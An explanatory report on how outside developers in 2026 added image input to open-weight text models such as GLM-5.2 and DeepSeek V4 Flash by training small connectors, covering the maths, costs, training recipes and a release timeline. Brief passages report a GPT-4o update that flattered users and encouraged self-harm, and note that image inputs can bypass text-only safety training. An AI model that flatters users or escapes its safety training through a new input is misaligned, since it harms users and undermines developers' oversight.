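# Adding Vision, Audio and Sensor Inputs to Open-Weight Language Models: Cost, Safety and Release Decisions

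## Background: text-only models, encoders and the question of release

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, a large language model with 744 billion parameters that accepts only text. By late July an outside company, Baseten, had added image input by training about 50 million new parameters, without changing any of the original ones. Baseten's *GLM 5.2 With Vision* describes the project.

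Cases like this raise three questions. The first is what the method costs, who can use it, and how well the resulting models handle images, sound or sensor readings. The second is whether safety findings about the original model still hold after someone adds a new input, since the testers worked with a model that accepted only text. The third is what follows for developers who release text first and hold back other inputs, and for rules that must specify who is responsible for the modified model.

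### What a release of weights contains

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The weights are the numbers that set those strengths. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an algorithm adjusts the weights during training whenever the model makes a mistake. The adjusted weights hold what the model has learned. "Parameters" covers the weights and a few other learned numbers, but most writers use the two terms interchangeably. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a set of files.

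GLM-5.2's files total 1.51 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Willison puts the model at 753 billion parameters, while Z.ai's own repository, *GLM 5*, lists it at 744 billion. The larger figure counts every parameter in the released files, which SemiAnalysis gives as 753,329,940,480. At two bytes per parameter, that comes to 1.51 terabytes.

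Z.ai's repository lists about 40 billion active parameters for GLM-5.2, meaning those that take part in any one step. The model is a mixture of experts, a design in which many layers contain a large set of parallel sub-networks (the "experts") and a small router picks a few of them for each piece of text. The active parameters determine how much computation each step takes, but all 744 billion must be available in memory, so the total determines how much hardware a user needs to load the model. Even a compressed version of Baseten's model, at roughly one byte per parameter, needs eight data-centre graphics processors.

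An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, distinguishes this from "open source" because most developers who publish weights withhold their training data and training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects to the term "open source" because it overstates how transparent such releases are. This lack of transparency matters a good deal to anyone who wants to reproduce a model, but much less to someone who wants to add an input to it. Baseten needed the finished weights of GLM-5.2, but not the data behind them. It also didn't need permission, because Z.ai published the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter it and sell the result.

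### From text to vectors

Before a language model can process a sentence, a piece of software called a tokeniser cuts the sentence into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model's first component is a table with one row for every vocabulary entry, and each row is a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Engineers call this vector the token's embedding. In GLM-5.2 it has 6,144 entries, according to Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, the technical card for the modified model. If the tokens of a sentence are $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and the table is $E$, the model looks up

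$$x_i = E[t_i], \qquad x_i \in \mathbb{R}^{6144},$$

and passes the sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to its layers.

From this point on, the model works only with vectors. Each layer combines information across positions using attention, a mechanism that gives more influence to relevant positions, and passes on a revised set of vectors. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one of the high-scoring tokens, appends it to the text and runs the process again.

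The layers do the same arithmetic on any list of 6,144 numbers, whether or not it is a row of the embedding table. Because the table has a finite number of rows, nearly all possible vectors correspond to no token. Someone who can compute suitable vectors from a photograph can therefore insert them into the sequence beside the vectors for the words "What is in this picture?", and the model will process them all.

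This is also why the method depends on open weights. Developers offer several more limited kinds of access, which Bengio and colleagues place on a scale: a chat application, a programming interface (API) through which customers send requests, and an interface for further training on the customer's own examples. In an ordinary text-only service, the customer sends text and the provider's software does the lookup, so the customer cannot supply their own vector. Someone with the weights can skip the lookup and give the model a vector directly.

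### Encoders and frozen networks

An encoder is a network that turns an image, a sound or another signal into a list of vectors. A typical image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and converts each patch to a vector. It then passes these vectors through layers much like those of a language model, except that every patch can draw on every other, whereas a token in a language model normally draws only on the tokens before it. Early layers of an image network tend to pick out edges and simple shapes, and later ones combine these into faces or objects.

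Encoders are much smaller than the language models they serve, and developers reuse them freely. Baseten took its encoder from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI that already accepted images. The encoder has 466 million parameters, about 0.04 per cent of Kimi K2.6. Moonshot had itself made the encoder by further training SigLIP, which Google trained in 2023 to match pictures with their captions.

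The encoder's vectors have 1,152 entries each and encode information in a way that GLM-5.2 was not trained to process. A connector, which Baseten and many others call a projector, is a small network trained to map these vectors into the language model's input space. Baseten trained only the connector and kept the encoder and the language model frozen, meaning that their weights did not change during training.

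In ordinary training, the algorithm runs an example through the network, measures the error, works out for each parameter which direction of change would reduce that error, and moves each parameter a little that way. Freezing a part of the network means leaving its parameters out of the last step. With $\theta$ for the language model's parameters, $\psi$ for the encoder's and $\varphi$ for the connector's, each step is

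$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \eta\, \nabla_{\varphi} L(\theta, \psi, \varphi),$$

where $L$ is the error and $\eta$ the size of the step. Both $\theta$ and $\psi$ appear in the formula because the calculation runs through the whole assembly: the error shows up in the language model's answer, and the algorithm has to trace it back through all the layers to reach the connector. But only $\varphi$ moves. CosmicRaisins, in *GLM 5.2 with vision!*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, quotes Baseten's statement that the two frozen parts are "byte-identical to their upstream releases". The new parameters number 49.5 million, or one for roughly every 15,000 in GLM-5.2.

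Freezing the language model's weights guarantees that a text-only prompt goes through the same calculation as in the original model, because the connector is not used. The model should therefore answer and refuse such prompts as the original does. There is no such guarantee for a prompt that contains an image, because the layers then receive vectors that may lie far from any row of the embedding table, and the developer's safety training used only text.

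### Grafts, jointly trained models and modalities

A graft is a language model joined in this way to a separately trained encoder, usually by someone other than the model's developer. In a jointly trained model, the language part learned from images or other signals together with text. Both can have an encoder, a connector and a language model in sequence, but their weights were trained differently. The developer of a jointly trained model can include images in safety training and pre-release tests. Z.ai could do neither for Baseten's graft, because it did not exist when Z.ai released the weights.

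Some people who build a graft then also train the language model so that the parts work better together. Once they do, the guarantee about text-only prompts no longer applies.

Willison notes that in June 2026 Z.ai had a separate family of vision models, most recently GLM-5V-Turbo, whose weights it had not published. In November the company launched GLM-5.4 with visual understanding built in, and TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that customers got it through a subscription plan (Zhipu is the company's other name). Z.ai therefore sold image input as a service, while the model it released for download in June took only text.

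Text, images, sound and sensor readings are modalities, and a model can accept some as input and produce some as output. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026), a model card for the original release, lists text as both the input and output type. A graft like Baseten's changes only the input. The model still computes scores over a vocabulary of tokens, so it can write about a photograph but cannot produce one. Generating pictures or speech requires a different trained component at the output.

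A text-only model can draw to some extent, because its output can include code. Willison asked the original GLM-5.2, which could not yet take images as input, for a pelican riding a bicycle. The model wrote the drawing in SVG, a text format that web browsers display as graphics.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two episodes at OpenAI that show the difference between running a model as a service and publishing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which users could reach only through the company's own systems. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. By the time the paper was written, people were downloading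 that model more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no equivalent way to undo the release.

A model's weights are files, and every copy works without the developer's help, on machines the developer cannot observe. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Removal does little against someone who kept a copy or knows where to find one. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control over the copies. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them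 afterwards.

Users often want this permanence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says one benefit of open weights is that they give users a base no provider can change or withdraw. It also says that the developer permanently gives up control over who has access, the chance to improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, and the ability to withdraw the model.

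Because released weights cannot be recalled, people can try to graft later encoders onto a text-only model released in June 2026. The developer decides on the release based on the model as it stands and the tools that exist that day, but the weights stay available to anyone who later has a better encoder, a cheaper training method or a kind of sensor that nobody had in mind.

### Capability diffusion

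Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the few who first had it to many others. Releasing weights is the most direct route, but abilities also spread in other ways, such as distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues warn that distillation can speed the spread of advanced abilities even from models whose weights are secret.

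Researchers usually measure diffusion by how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts this delay at several months and treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable. AISI describes the delay as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed systems to prepare before others obtain similar abilities without the safeguards. A developer who releases a text model but withholds image input creates a similar, smaller delay for one modality, which lasted about six weeks with GLM-5.2.

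A modification can spread without many skilled people. Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of an open-weight model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like the original developer's. They argue that what passes between these groups matters more than any one group, because a professional team can do the difficult modification once and publish it for ordinary users to download. They are discussing the removal of safeguards, but grafts spread in the same way. Baseten trained the connector and put the finished model online. CosmicRaisins then adapted it to run on four linked DGX Sparks, small desktop computers that NVIDIA sells for AI work, without having to train another connector.

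How much had spread in this case is debatable. Anyone could already download Kimi K2.6, which accepted images, so image input on an open-weight model was not new. Baseten added image input to GLM-5.2, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked in June as the strongest open-weight model. Moonshot had released the encoder and Z.ai the language model, but neither had released the two together.

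## How a connector makes an image readable to a language model

Suppose a user gives Baseten's modified GLM-5.2 a photograph of a dog on a lawn, 448 pixels wide and 392 high, and asks what animal it shows. The encoder from Kimi K2.6, called MoonViT, cuts the photograph into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 32 columns and 28 rows, or 896 patches. The encoder's layers turn each patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers. With $x$ for the photograph and $E$ for the encoder, the output is

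$$V = E(x), \qquad V \in \mathbb{R}^{896 \times 1152}.$$

The connector, $P$, groups the patches into blocks of two by two and lays the four vectors of each block end to end. This leaves 224 vectors of 4 × 1,152 = 4,608 numbers. Two layers of arithmetic then turn each of them into a vector of 6,144 numbers, the length of a GLM-5.2 embedding:

$$Z = P(V), \qquad Z \in \mathbb{R}^{224 \times 6144}.$$

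Each row of $Z$ covers an area of 28 by 28 pixels. Grouping the patches saves a lot of computation, because the language model processes every row in each of its 78 layers. Baseten allows up to 4,096 rows per image, or 16,384 patches. The connector handles each block separately, so it cannot relate the dog's head to its tail. The encoder does some of the work of relating parts of the image beforehand, and the language model does the rest.

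To insert the rows of $Z$ into the prompt, the serving software first writes a run of placeholder tokens, one per row, between a marker that opens the image and one that closes it. It looks up embeddings for the whole prompt as usual, then overwrites the placeholders' embeddings with the rows of $Z$. A second graft of the same language model, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, works this way, with an encoder from Google's Gemma 4 and up to 1,120 placeholders per image. According to its model card, GLM-5.2's formatting template replaces an attached image with a disclaimer that the model can't see images, so users have to change a setting for the placeholders to reach the prompt.

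From here on the language model does what it always does. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, give the fullest account of Baseten's method, and in the notation of the previous section their formula for the whole system is

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f_\theta\big(a \mid [\,Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $\mathrm{emb}$ the ordinary lookup in the embedding table and $f_\theta$ the frozen language model. The semicolon joins two sequences end to end. In Baseten's graft the rows of $Z$ do not resemble the embeddings of any words.

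### Training through a frozen model

The training data are triples of an image, a question and a correct answer. For each triple, the system computes the probability that the language model would produce the correct answer, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

$$L(\varphi) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \log p\big(a_{i,t} \mid x_i, q_i, a_{i,<t}\big),$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the $i$-th answer and $\varphi$ stands for the connector's parameters. A correct token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it gives 0.01 adds 4.6.

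Nobody knows what $Z$ ought to be for the photograph of the dog. No list of correct vectors exists that a trainer could compare with the connector's output. The only thing known to be right is the word "dog" in the answer, so the algorithm starts from there. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\, \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \varphi},$$

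where $z_k$ is the $k$-th row of $Z$. The factor $\partial z_k / \partial \varphi$ involves only the connector and costs little. But $\partial L / \partial z_k$ measures how the error would change if that one image vector moved slightly, and this depends on everything the language model does with the vector in all its layers. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, set out this calculation for a text-only model whose weights stay fixed.

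Training 50 million parameters in a model of 744 billion therefore costs far more than the ratio suggests, but leaving the language model's weights unchanged does save time. *Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026) measured the saving on language models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. Training the connector alone processed about twice as many examples per hour as training it together with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the language model's layers.

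The gradient stops at the connector, so it doesn't have to pass back through the encoder, whose output for a given image never changes. The developer a480, who added MoonViT to the 284-billion-parameter model DeepSeek V4 Flash, computed and stored the encoder's output for 100,000 training examples in advance. The language model was harder to work with because, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-NVFP4*, the compressed version that people download to run it comes with software that can't compute gradients for the model's inputs. For training, a480 had to rebuild the model at two bytes per parameter, which takes roughly 570 gigabytes, compared with 168 for the compressed files. After training, a480 attached the finished connector to the compressed version.

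### Counting the parameters of one connector

a480 lists the connector's layers, so anyone can check its size by hand.

| Step | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm(1152) | 1,152 scales + 1,152 offsets | 2,304 |
| Merging of 2×2 patches into 4,608 numbers | rearrangement only | 0 |
| Linear(4608, 4608) | 4,608 × 4,608 + 4,608 | 21,238,272 |
| GELU | fixed function | 0 |
| Linear(4608, 4096) | 4,608 × 4,096 + 4,096 | 18,878,464 |
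| Total | | 40,119,040 |

LayerNorm brings the numbers in each patch vector to a common scale. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds an offset, so it has one parameter for every pair of input and output numbers, plus one for each output. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones toward zero. Without it, the two linear layers would be equivalent to a single one, because the product of two matrices is another matrix.

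The total is about 0.014 per cent of 284 billion. The same calculation for GLM-5.2, which has 6,144 outputs instead of 4,096, gives 49,558,272, in line with Baseten's figure of 49.5 million. The connector's size depends on the length of the vectors on either side of it, and not on the number of layers or experts in the language model, which is why its share becomes so small in the largest models. Builders can also choose a larger connector for the same language model. The one in *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* maps 5,376 numbers to 8,192 and then to 6,144, which takes about 94 million parameters.

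DeepSeek V4 Flash needed one more part, which has no trainable parameters. The model routes each text token to experts using its number in the vocabulary, but an image vector has no such number. a480 gave the image positions numbers from a fixed set of 64, in rotation, and left the text tokens' numbers unchanged.

### Where the method came from, and why it fell out of favour

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues named their 2021 system Frozen because they kept the weights of its 7-billion-parameter language model fixed. They trained the image encoder from scratch on about three million captioned pictures, and a linear layer turned its output into two vectors for each picture. When they also trained the language model, the system answered fewer questions about photographs correctly (24.0 per cent against 29.5). They attribute this to captioned images being so much scarcer than text that the language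 model loses more than it gains from training on them.

A year later, in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze the image encoder as well. They trained only one linear layer between an existing encoder and GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. The combined system performed about as well at captioning images and answering questions about them as MAGMA, a similar system that also tuned the image encoder and added trainable adapters to the language model.

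Their comparison of encoders is still useful to anyone choosing one. CLIP had learned from pictures with captions, a second encoder from pictures with category labels, and BEIT from pictures alone. All three conveyed visual properties such as an animal's size. With BEIT, however, the language model often got the kind of animal wrong, calling an elephant a hippo, for example. Connecting an encoder to a language model is evidently easier when the encoder's training included language, as it did for MoonViT's ancestor SigLIP.

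Two systems from 2023, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, set the pattern for later work. BLIP-2 kept the image encoder and the language model frozen and linked them with a more elaborate connector than LLaVA's. LLaVA first trained its connector alone on captions, then trained the connector and the language model together on questions and instructions. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, describe these two stages as the standard procedure since then. Connector-only training is now used mostly as a warm-up before joint training.

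The reason was disappointing results. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, which both use a frozen language model, scored 34.0 and 27.6 per cent on MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions with pictures. Lee and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Dai and colleagues, say the accepted explanation was that the connector had too little capacity. This explanation is intuitive, since a few million parameters have to carry over everything a picture might contain.

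But the language models of that time were also small and weak by present standards, and low scores alone can't separate the two causes. Lee and colleagues held the connector at about 50 million parameters and varied the language model. On a harder version of the same exam, scores rose from 31.9 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter model to 45.3 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter one. In *Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) varied the connector instead. When they replaced an ordinary connector with one about as large as a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, the average score fell from 49.6 to 34.1. The larger connector started from random values and may have had too little data, so this doesn't prove that connector capacity never matters, but it does make capacity a poor explanation for the early failures.

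### Baseten's October 2026 recipe

Lee and colleagues trained connectors from MoonViT to GLM-5.2, its successor GLM-5.3, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. In every case they changed only the connector. They calculated a starting point for it, then trained it in two rounds.

The starting point takes advantage of the fact that MoonViT already has a working connector, the one Moonshot trained for Kimi K2.6. Its output suits Kimi's embedding space and not the target model's. The vocabularies overlap, though. In the Qwen3 case, 95,369 tokens occur in both, so each of them has a vector in Kimi's table and another in the target's. Lee and colleagues look for the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that best turn one set of vectors into the other:

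$$W^*, c^* = \arg\min_{W,\,c} \frac{\sum_{t} \lVert W e_t^{\mathrm{src}} + c - e_t^{\mathrm{tgt}} \rVert^2}{\sum_{t} \lVert e_t^{\mathrm{tgt}} \rVert^2}.$$

This is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a line through points, with vectors in place of single numbers. It takes minutes on one graphics processor. Because the old connector ends in a linear layer with matrix $W_2$ and offset $b_2$, the translation folds into that layer:

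$$W_2' = W^* W_2, \qquad b_2' = W^* b_2 + c^*.$$

The new connector has the same form as the old one and sends its output to the right space, but the translation is rough. For the Qwen3 models, the remaining error, measured by the fraction above, was between 0.77 and 0.89, where 0 is a perfect fit and 1 is the error from predicting zero for everything. Lee and colleagues treat the translation as a coarse orientation and leave the rest to training.

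How much a coarse orientation can do is the subject of Gröger and colleagues' paper. They calculate a connector without any captions at all. They find the directions in which the encoder's vectors vary most and the directions in which the word embeddings vary most, pair them by rank, and rescale:

$$W = U_{\mathrm{text}}\, \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{text}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{image}}}\right) U_{\mathrm{image}}^{\top}, \qquad b = \mu_{\mathrm{text}} - W \mu_{\mathrm{image}}.$$

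The columns of $U$ are the directions, $\sigma$ is the spread along each and $\mu$ is the average vector. The formula only moves the image vectors into the region where word embeddings lie, without linking a picture of a dog to the word "dog". Yet in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model, it led to better final scores than a connector trained on 558,000 captioned images. In the other four, it reached on average 98 per cent of the trained connector's scores. Gröger and colleagues also found that 10 to 20 per cent of those captions gave most of the benefit of the full set.

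Savings of this size may not carry over to a graft that keeps the language model frozen. All these scores come from models whose language part Gröger and colleagues trained afterwards on 665,000 further examples, so it could adapt to whatever the connector produced. A frozen language model can't adapt, so the connector has to learn the fine correspondences as well.

In the first round of training, Lee and colleagues used 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote the questions and answers. They trained the connector on the whole set twice, in 2,048 steps.

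In all the Qwen3 runs, the loss dropped quickly at first, hardly moved for hundreds of steps, and then fell suddenly. With the 14-billion-parameter model, this sudden fall took it from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps. Lee and colleagues compare this to "grokking", in which a network seems stuck for a long time and then abruptly learns its task. The connector was already useful during the flat stretch, when the loss on 16 test examples was about 0.9 with the image and 4.01 without it. Lee and colleagues also changed where the image vectors sit in the prompt and whether those vectors can draw on later ones. Across these variants, the sudden fall came as early as step 647 and as late as step 1,230, but the final result changed little. They suggest that during the flat stretch the connector already passes on information about the image, but not yet in a form that the frozen model can use well. This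 fits the evidence, though each variant ran only once.

As a side effect, the first round can make a model skip its reasoning. Qwen3 and GLM-5.2 can write out their reasoning in a separate block of text before they answer. That block was always empty in the training conversations, so the connector learned to produce image vectors that make an immediate answer likely. With reasoning switched on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote any reasoning in only 19 per cent of its answers to the harder exam, compared with 81 per cent for the 14-billion model. The language models' weights had not changed. Lee and colleagues liken behaviour that enters through the connector to an instruction in the prompt, which a stronger instruction can override.

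The second round brings the reasoning back with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training makes the better ones more likely. The tasks are 16,384 competition mathematics problems, each turned into a picture of its text. The written prompt only asks the model to solve the problem in the image, so there is no way to score without reading the picture. For each problem the model writes eight solutions, and each valid solution earns

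$$R = 0.25\,[\text{correct format}] + 0.25\,[\text{some reasoning}] + 0.5\,[\text{correct answer}],$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the average of the eight rewards and dividing by their spread gives each solution an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The algorithm then adjusts the connector so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely. A solution that runs past 6,144 tokens usually breaks off before its reasoning block closes and earns nothing, which keeps the reasoning short.

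These weights apply to the Qwen3 runs, and the GLM-5.2 and Nemotron runs divided the reward differently. Reasoning returned at every size tested, which is less surprising given that a quarter of the reward goes to any reasoning, good or bad. On the harder exam, the second round added five to six points for the two smallest Qwen3 models, about one point at 14 billion parameters and nothing at 32 billion. Larger models mostly went back to reasoning when prompted to.

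### The July 2026 recipe

Baseten's blog post of July describes an earlier and simpler procedure for GLM-5.2. The connector started from random values, with no least-squares step. The training set had 66,000 public images with questions and answers. Baseten kept the answers short because longer descriptions had prevented the sudden fall in loss. It guesses that a long description contains many wording choices the language model would not have made, so the loss stays high however well the connector works.

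With short answers, the loss fell suddenly after about 900 steps, near the end of the first pass through the data. Lee and colleagues call the flat stretch and sudden fall a feature of the Qwen3 family, because the loss for GLM-5.2 went down smoothly in their October run. But GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern in the July run. The better starting point may have removed it in October, though the Qwen3 runs had the same kind of start and still got stuck. Baseten hasn't compared the two starts on GLM-5.2 with everything else equal.

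The July model lost its reasoning completely. In the second round, none of the answers in the first four batches of 512 contained any reasoning. One answer in the fifth batch did, and it earned enough reward to make the model reason more often, after which the reward climbed quickly towards 0.8. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally, so this run depended on an answer like that one appearing.

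### Other ways to connect an encoder

The 2026 grafts usually use the two-layer network, but there are several alternatives. *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (Yue, Singla and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest saving, which comes from training the encoder on a cut-down copy of the language model.

| Design | What the builder trains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | One matrix, about 12.6 million parameters for Merullo and colleagues' version with CLIP | 15,000 training steps through a 6-billion-parameter model |
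| Two-layer network | 40 to 94 million parameters in the 2026 grafts | Each step runs through the full language model and back |
| Query-based resampler | A small attention network and its query vectors | More to train, but fewer image vectors for the language model to process |
| Cross-attention | New attention layers alongside the language model's own | Extra computation only for prompts with images |
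| Small vision-language model as encoder | For Yu and colleagues, the connector first and then all parts | 14% more training computation with a 4-billion-parameter model, 2% more with 32 billion |
| Encoder trained on a surrogate | For Yue and colleagues, the connector, part of the encoder and one surrogate layer, then the full system | 19.17 hours on 128 processors instead of 34.79 |

A linear map performs nearly as well as the two-layer network. Gröger and colleagues compared them on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. After conventional training, the linear map averaged 39.9 over 16 benchmarks and the two-layer network 41.6. When both began from the calculated starting point, the linear map scored slightly higher, at 44.7 against 44.2. The second layer may help more by compensating for a bad starting point than by improving the finished model. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes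 from a single small language model whose own weights were again trained afterwards.

A query-based resampler holds a fixed set of trained vectors, called queries, and each query uses attention to collect information from all the image patches. BLIP-2 used a resampler called the Q-Former, and DeepMind's Flamingo had a similar part in 2022. The language model receives one vector per query, whatever the size of the image. Large images therefore take less compute to process, but small details may be lost because there are too few vectors to hold them.

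Cross-attention keeps the image out of the text sequence altogether. The builder adds new layers in which each text position can look up information in the encoder's output. If $h$ is the vector at a text position, a typical layer computes

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(hW_Q)(VW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V W_V,$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are new trained matrices and $d$ is the length of the vectors that the formula compares. The softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. umans-ai's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision* joins the encoder of Kimi K3 to a later version of DeepSeek V4 Flash in this manner. A prompt without an image skips the new layers, just as it skips the connector in other grafts.

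Yu and colleagues replace the encoder with a complete small vision-language model. The image passes through an ordinary encoder, then through the layers of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and then through a connector into the large model. The small model's language layers do part of the translation in advance and account for most of the improvement. When Yu and colleagues removed those layers but kept the encoder trained with them, the gain in the average score shrank from 3.4 points to 0.7. They also trained the large model in their second stage, so their results don't show how well the design would work with a frozen language model.

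Training the large model can weaken its existing abilities. In Yu and colleagues' standard version of Qwen3-4B, without the extra small model, the score on a mathematics test fell from 84.8 to 36.4 after image training. With the small model in front, it fell to 54.2. Iskandar and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to describe three-dimensional objects. After joint training, its score on school mathematics fell from 87 per cent to under 1 per cent, and it could no longer write working code. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its mathematical ability but became worse at following instructions. Their training data consisted almost entirely of descriptions of objects and questions about them, and a broader mixture would probably do less harm. The versions in which they trained only the connector recognised objects about as well and left the language model unchanged.

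Yue and colleagues observe that a language model's early and late layers do different work. They convert the vectors after each layer of Llama-70B into a prediction of the next token and measure how far it is from the model's final prediction. From about layer 40 of 80 onwards, the predictions get steadily closer to the final one. They keep the layers before that point and the last layer, and replace those in between with a single layer, which gives a surrogate with 37 billion parameters. Because the surrogate has the same early layers as Llama-70B, image vectors that work with it should also work with Llama-70B.

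In a test with a smaller Llama model, Yue and colleagues let some of the surrogate's early layers change during training. The surrogate then handled images better, but the encoder trained on it did badly in the original model.

Yue and colleagues' saving of about 45 per cent is for a system in which the large language model is also trained. Nearly all of the saving comes from that final training stage, which took 5.56 hours instead of 27.88 because a well-prepared encoder needs only a fifth of the data. A graft with a frozen language model has no such stage to shorten. A more relevant test for a graft is the one in which Yue and colleagues plugged the encoder straight into Llama-70B with no further training. The combination scored about as well as the conventional system did with 30 per cent of its training data, and preparing the encoder took 13.6 hours on 128 processors. The builder still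 needs nearly as much hardware as before, because the surrogate is half the size of Llama-70B, and a surrogate for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model would have 56 billion parameters.

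## How quickly and cheaply outsiders added vision in 2026

Z.ai gave paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026 and published the weights on 16 June, as Willison reported at the time. About a month later, Harry Partridge, a researcher at Baseten, described how to add image input by training only a connector. The exact day is uncertain. A developer called 0xSero soon set out to repeat the work and had a partly trained connector by 19 July. Its model card, *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)* (2026), lists 1,750 training steps at about 57 seconds each, or nearly 28 hours of computing. Partridge's description was therefore probably public by 18 July, 32 days after the weights were published.

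Partridge's original post, which 0xSero quotes in *fable-glm-vision*, invited interested readers to get in touch, so the finished weights may have come a little later than the description. Baseten had them online by late July. By then the publisher autotrust had released a second working graft, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, which uses Google's encoder instead of Moonshot's. Its card credits no earlier graft.

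The Chinese company DeepSeek released its text model V4 Flash on 24 April, along with the larger V4 Pro, according to *DeepSeek-V4 Preview Released* (2026). Outside grafts followed in early August. a480 used the April weights, while umans-ai used a 31 July update, which Willison (2026) lists at 304 billion parameters in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. The grafts came more than three months after the April release, but a480's came only about three weeks after Partridge described Baseten's method, which a480 followed.

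DeepSeek was meanwhile preparing its own image input. ArcThink's *DeepSeek V4 Vision Mode* reported that a "vision mode" setting appeared in the company's app five days after the April release. On 21 August DeepSeek opened an experimental model with image input to its API customers. SiliconANGLE reported that it was at first available only on the company's paid platform, but the weights were public by 31 August. The outsiders were therefore two to three weeks ahead of DeepSeek's hosted service and about four weeks ahead of its downloadable weights.

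| Date in 2026 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | | DeepSeek releases the text model |
| 29 April | | A "vision mode" setting appears in DeepSeek's app |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the text-only weights | |
| By about 18 July | Partridge describes the method | |
| 19 July | 0xSero has a partly trained connector | |
| By late July | Baseten and autotrust have published working grafts | |
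| 31 July | | DeepSeek updates the text weights |
| Early August | | a480 and umans-ai publish grafts |
| 21 August | | DeepSeek offers image input through its API |
| By 31 August | | DeepSeek publishes weights that accept images |
| October | Baseten publishes its improved recipe | |
| November | Z.ai launches GLM-5.4 with image input, as a service | |

DeepSeek trained its own version differently from the grafts. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running language models, describes the same language-model design with an encoder and connector of about 0.5 billion parameters on top. According to the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, the model also went through continued training. This changed its text abilities. SiliconANGLE reports that it scored higher than the text-only model on six of seven text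 benchmarks and lower on the seventh, which tests how well a model finds software vulnerabilities.

DeepSeek then built image input into the next model in the series. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists an encoder as part of the model and labels the launch weights 0909, which probably stands for 9 September. If so, a480's graft spent less than a month as the only practical way to use images with a downloaded DeepSeek V4 Flash, and DeepSeek replaced the underlying model within about five weeks.

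### How the method spread

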